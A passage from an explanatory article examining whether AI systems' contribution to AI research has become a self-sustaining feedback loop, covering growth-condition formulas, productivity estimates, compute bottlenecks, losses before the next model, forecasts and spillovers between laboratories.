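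The remaining factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time varied and were not clearly above zero. One influential trial, published in July 2025, found that AI slowed engineers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the staff survey is accurate and productivity has since risen fourfold, each point brought a gain of about 9%, because 16 successive 9% gains multiply to about four. At 15% a point, productivity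 would have risen more than ninefold.

The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own tasks, and labour is only one input to research, so the gain in total effort should be smaller still. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

That conclusion depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress the formula uses. The paper collects several, some for pretraining (the first main stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and some for all stages of development. The last two columns below are calculated from the first column, with research effort tripling each year, as in the paper.

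| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | ε needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest scale) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, used in the paper) | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 | 0.07 |

With the 10-fold estimate, published in February 2026, the threshold falls below the ε of 0.09 implied by the staff survey, so the condition holds. If productivity rose only twofold, the top of METR's range, ε is 0.04 and the condition fails again. The condition therefore holds only if both of the more generous figures are right. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower λ/β and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold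 in six months.

ε also changes over time. The estimate is an average over 16 points, and the latest models have probably contributed more than the first. For example, if productivity doubled over the last four points, ε over those points would be 0.17, above the paper's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have no such measurement, but they expect ε to be rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress.

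Forecasters also disagree, partly because they are forecasting different events. In a pilot study in August 2025, the median probability that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without any acceleration, because full automation does not make λ larger than β.

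### Does computing power hold research back?

AI research needs chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models, and the other 90% to experiments. If agents proposed ten times as many ideas but the company had only enough chips to test as many as before, research would speed up only if the agents chose better ideas or designed tests that needed fewer chips. If chips limited research in this way, ε would shrink as AI labour became abundant, and feedback that had passed the threshold could fall back below it.

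It is unclear how far thinking can substitute for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the nine economists, tried to estimate this in earlier work from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. OpenAI's records suggest that chips rarely stand idle. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

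A shortage of chips could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of this, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Progress in AI research would then have to wait for more chips, however good the agents became at finding algorithms. The pattern has another possible explanation, which is that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If so, they might find different algorithms once compute stopped growing.

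More capable AI can help a company earn more and so buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe these economic loops but leave them out of their calculation, because they expect the loops to be slower and would need to estimate five more quantities. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though outside investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. Chips also need buildings and power. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

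Another possibility is that AI speeds up only the parts of research that are easy to check. For example, a timer can immediately show whether a change to the code that runs a model made it faster, whereas the value of a new architecture may show only after an expensive training run. If two necessary processes each use half of a system's compute, reducing one to almost no compute only doubles the system's efficiency, and any further gain has to come from the other. Progress at a laboratory in this position would accelerate for a while and then slow. Agents might also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work, so an acceleration inside the laboratories would have little effect on the wider economy.

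### Losses and delays before the next model

Not every improvement that an agent finds ends up in the next model. Some fail in testing, some wait for review, and some clash with other changes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* represents these losses with a fraction χ, the share of the potential gain that gets through the whole development process. Its counterpart to the growth condition is

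χ × a / σ > 1

where a is the gain in research productivity from more capable AI, and σ is the rate at which progress becomes harder. If a is 3 and σ is 2, the ratio is 1.5 when every gain gets through, and improvements reinforce one another from one model to the next. If only half get through it is 0.75, and their effects fade.

χ can be low at a laboratory where agents work with little supervision, if much of what they produce fails evaluation or never gets into the next model, and high at one where people check everything quickly. Anthropic's index might therefore rise while χ fell, for instance if agents produced code faster than people could review it.

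Delay also limits growth. However fast research goes, an improvement can feed back into it only once the model containing that improvement starts doing research. If the ratio is 1.5 and this takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year. If it takes a year, the limit is 1.5 a year. In this feedback model, adding researchers and chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the ratio unless it also reduces the losses or strengthens the feedback.

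The speed of recent progress is therefore weak evidence of whether the ratio has passed 1. A company can advance quickly because it is spending heavily, and one whose ratio has just passed 1 may at first look no different from before. In one of the paper's scenarios, the ratio stays below 1 throughout, but feedback still shortens the time to a chosen threshold for human-level AI by 2.7 years, from 24 to about 21. The inputs are illustrative, so these times are not forecasts, but the scenario shows that AI can speed up its own development without self-sustaining acceleration.

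Laboratories also learn from one another through published papers, shared software and staff who change employers. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.8 from their own improvements and each gains another 0.3 from the other's. Neither would reach 1 alone, but the combined ratio is 1.1, so improvements passing back and forth between them would grow. A laboratory that measured only the feedback from its own improvements would miss this, however accurate the measurement.
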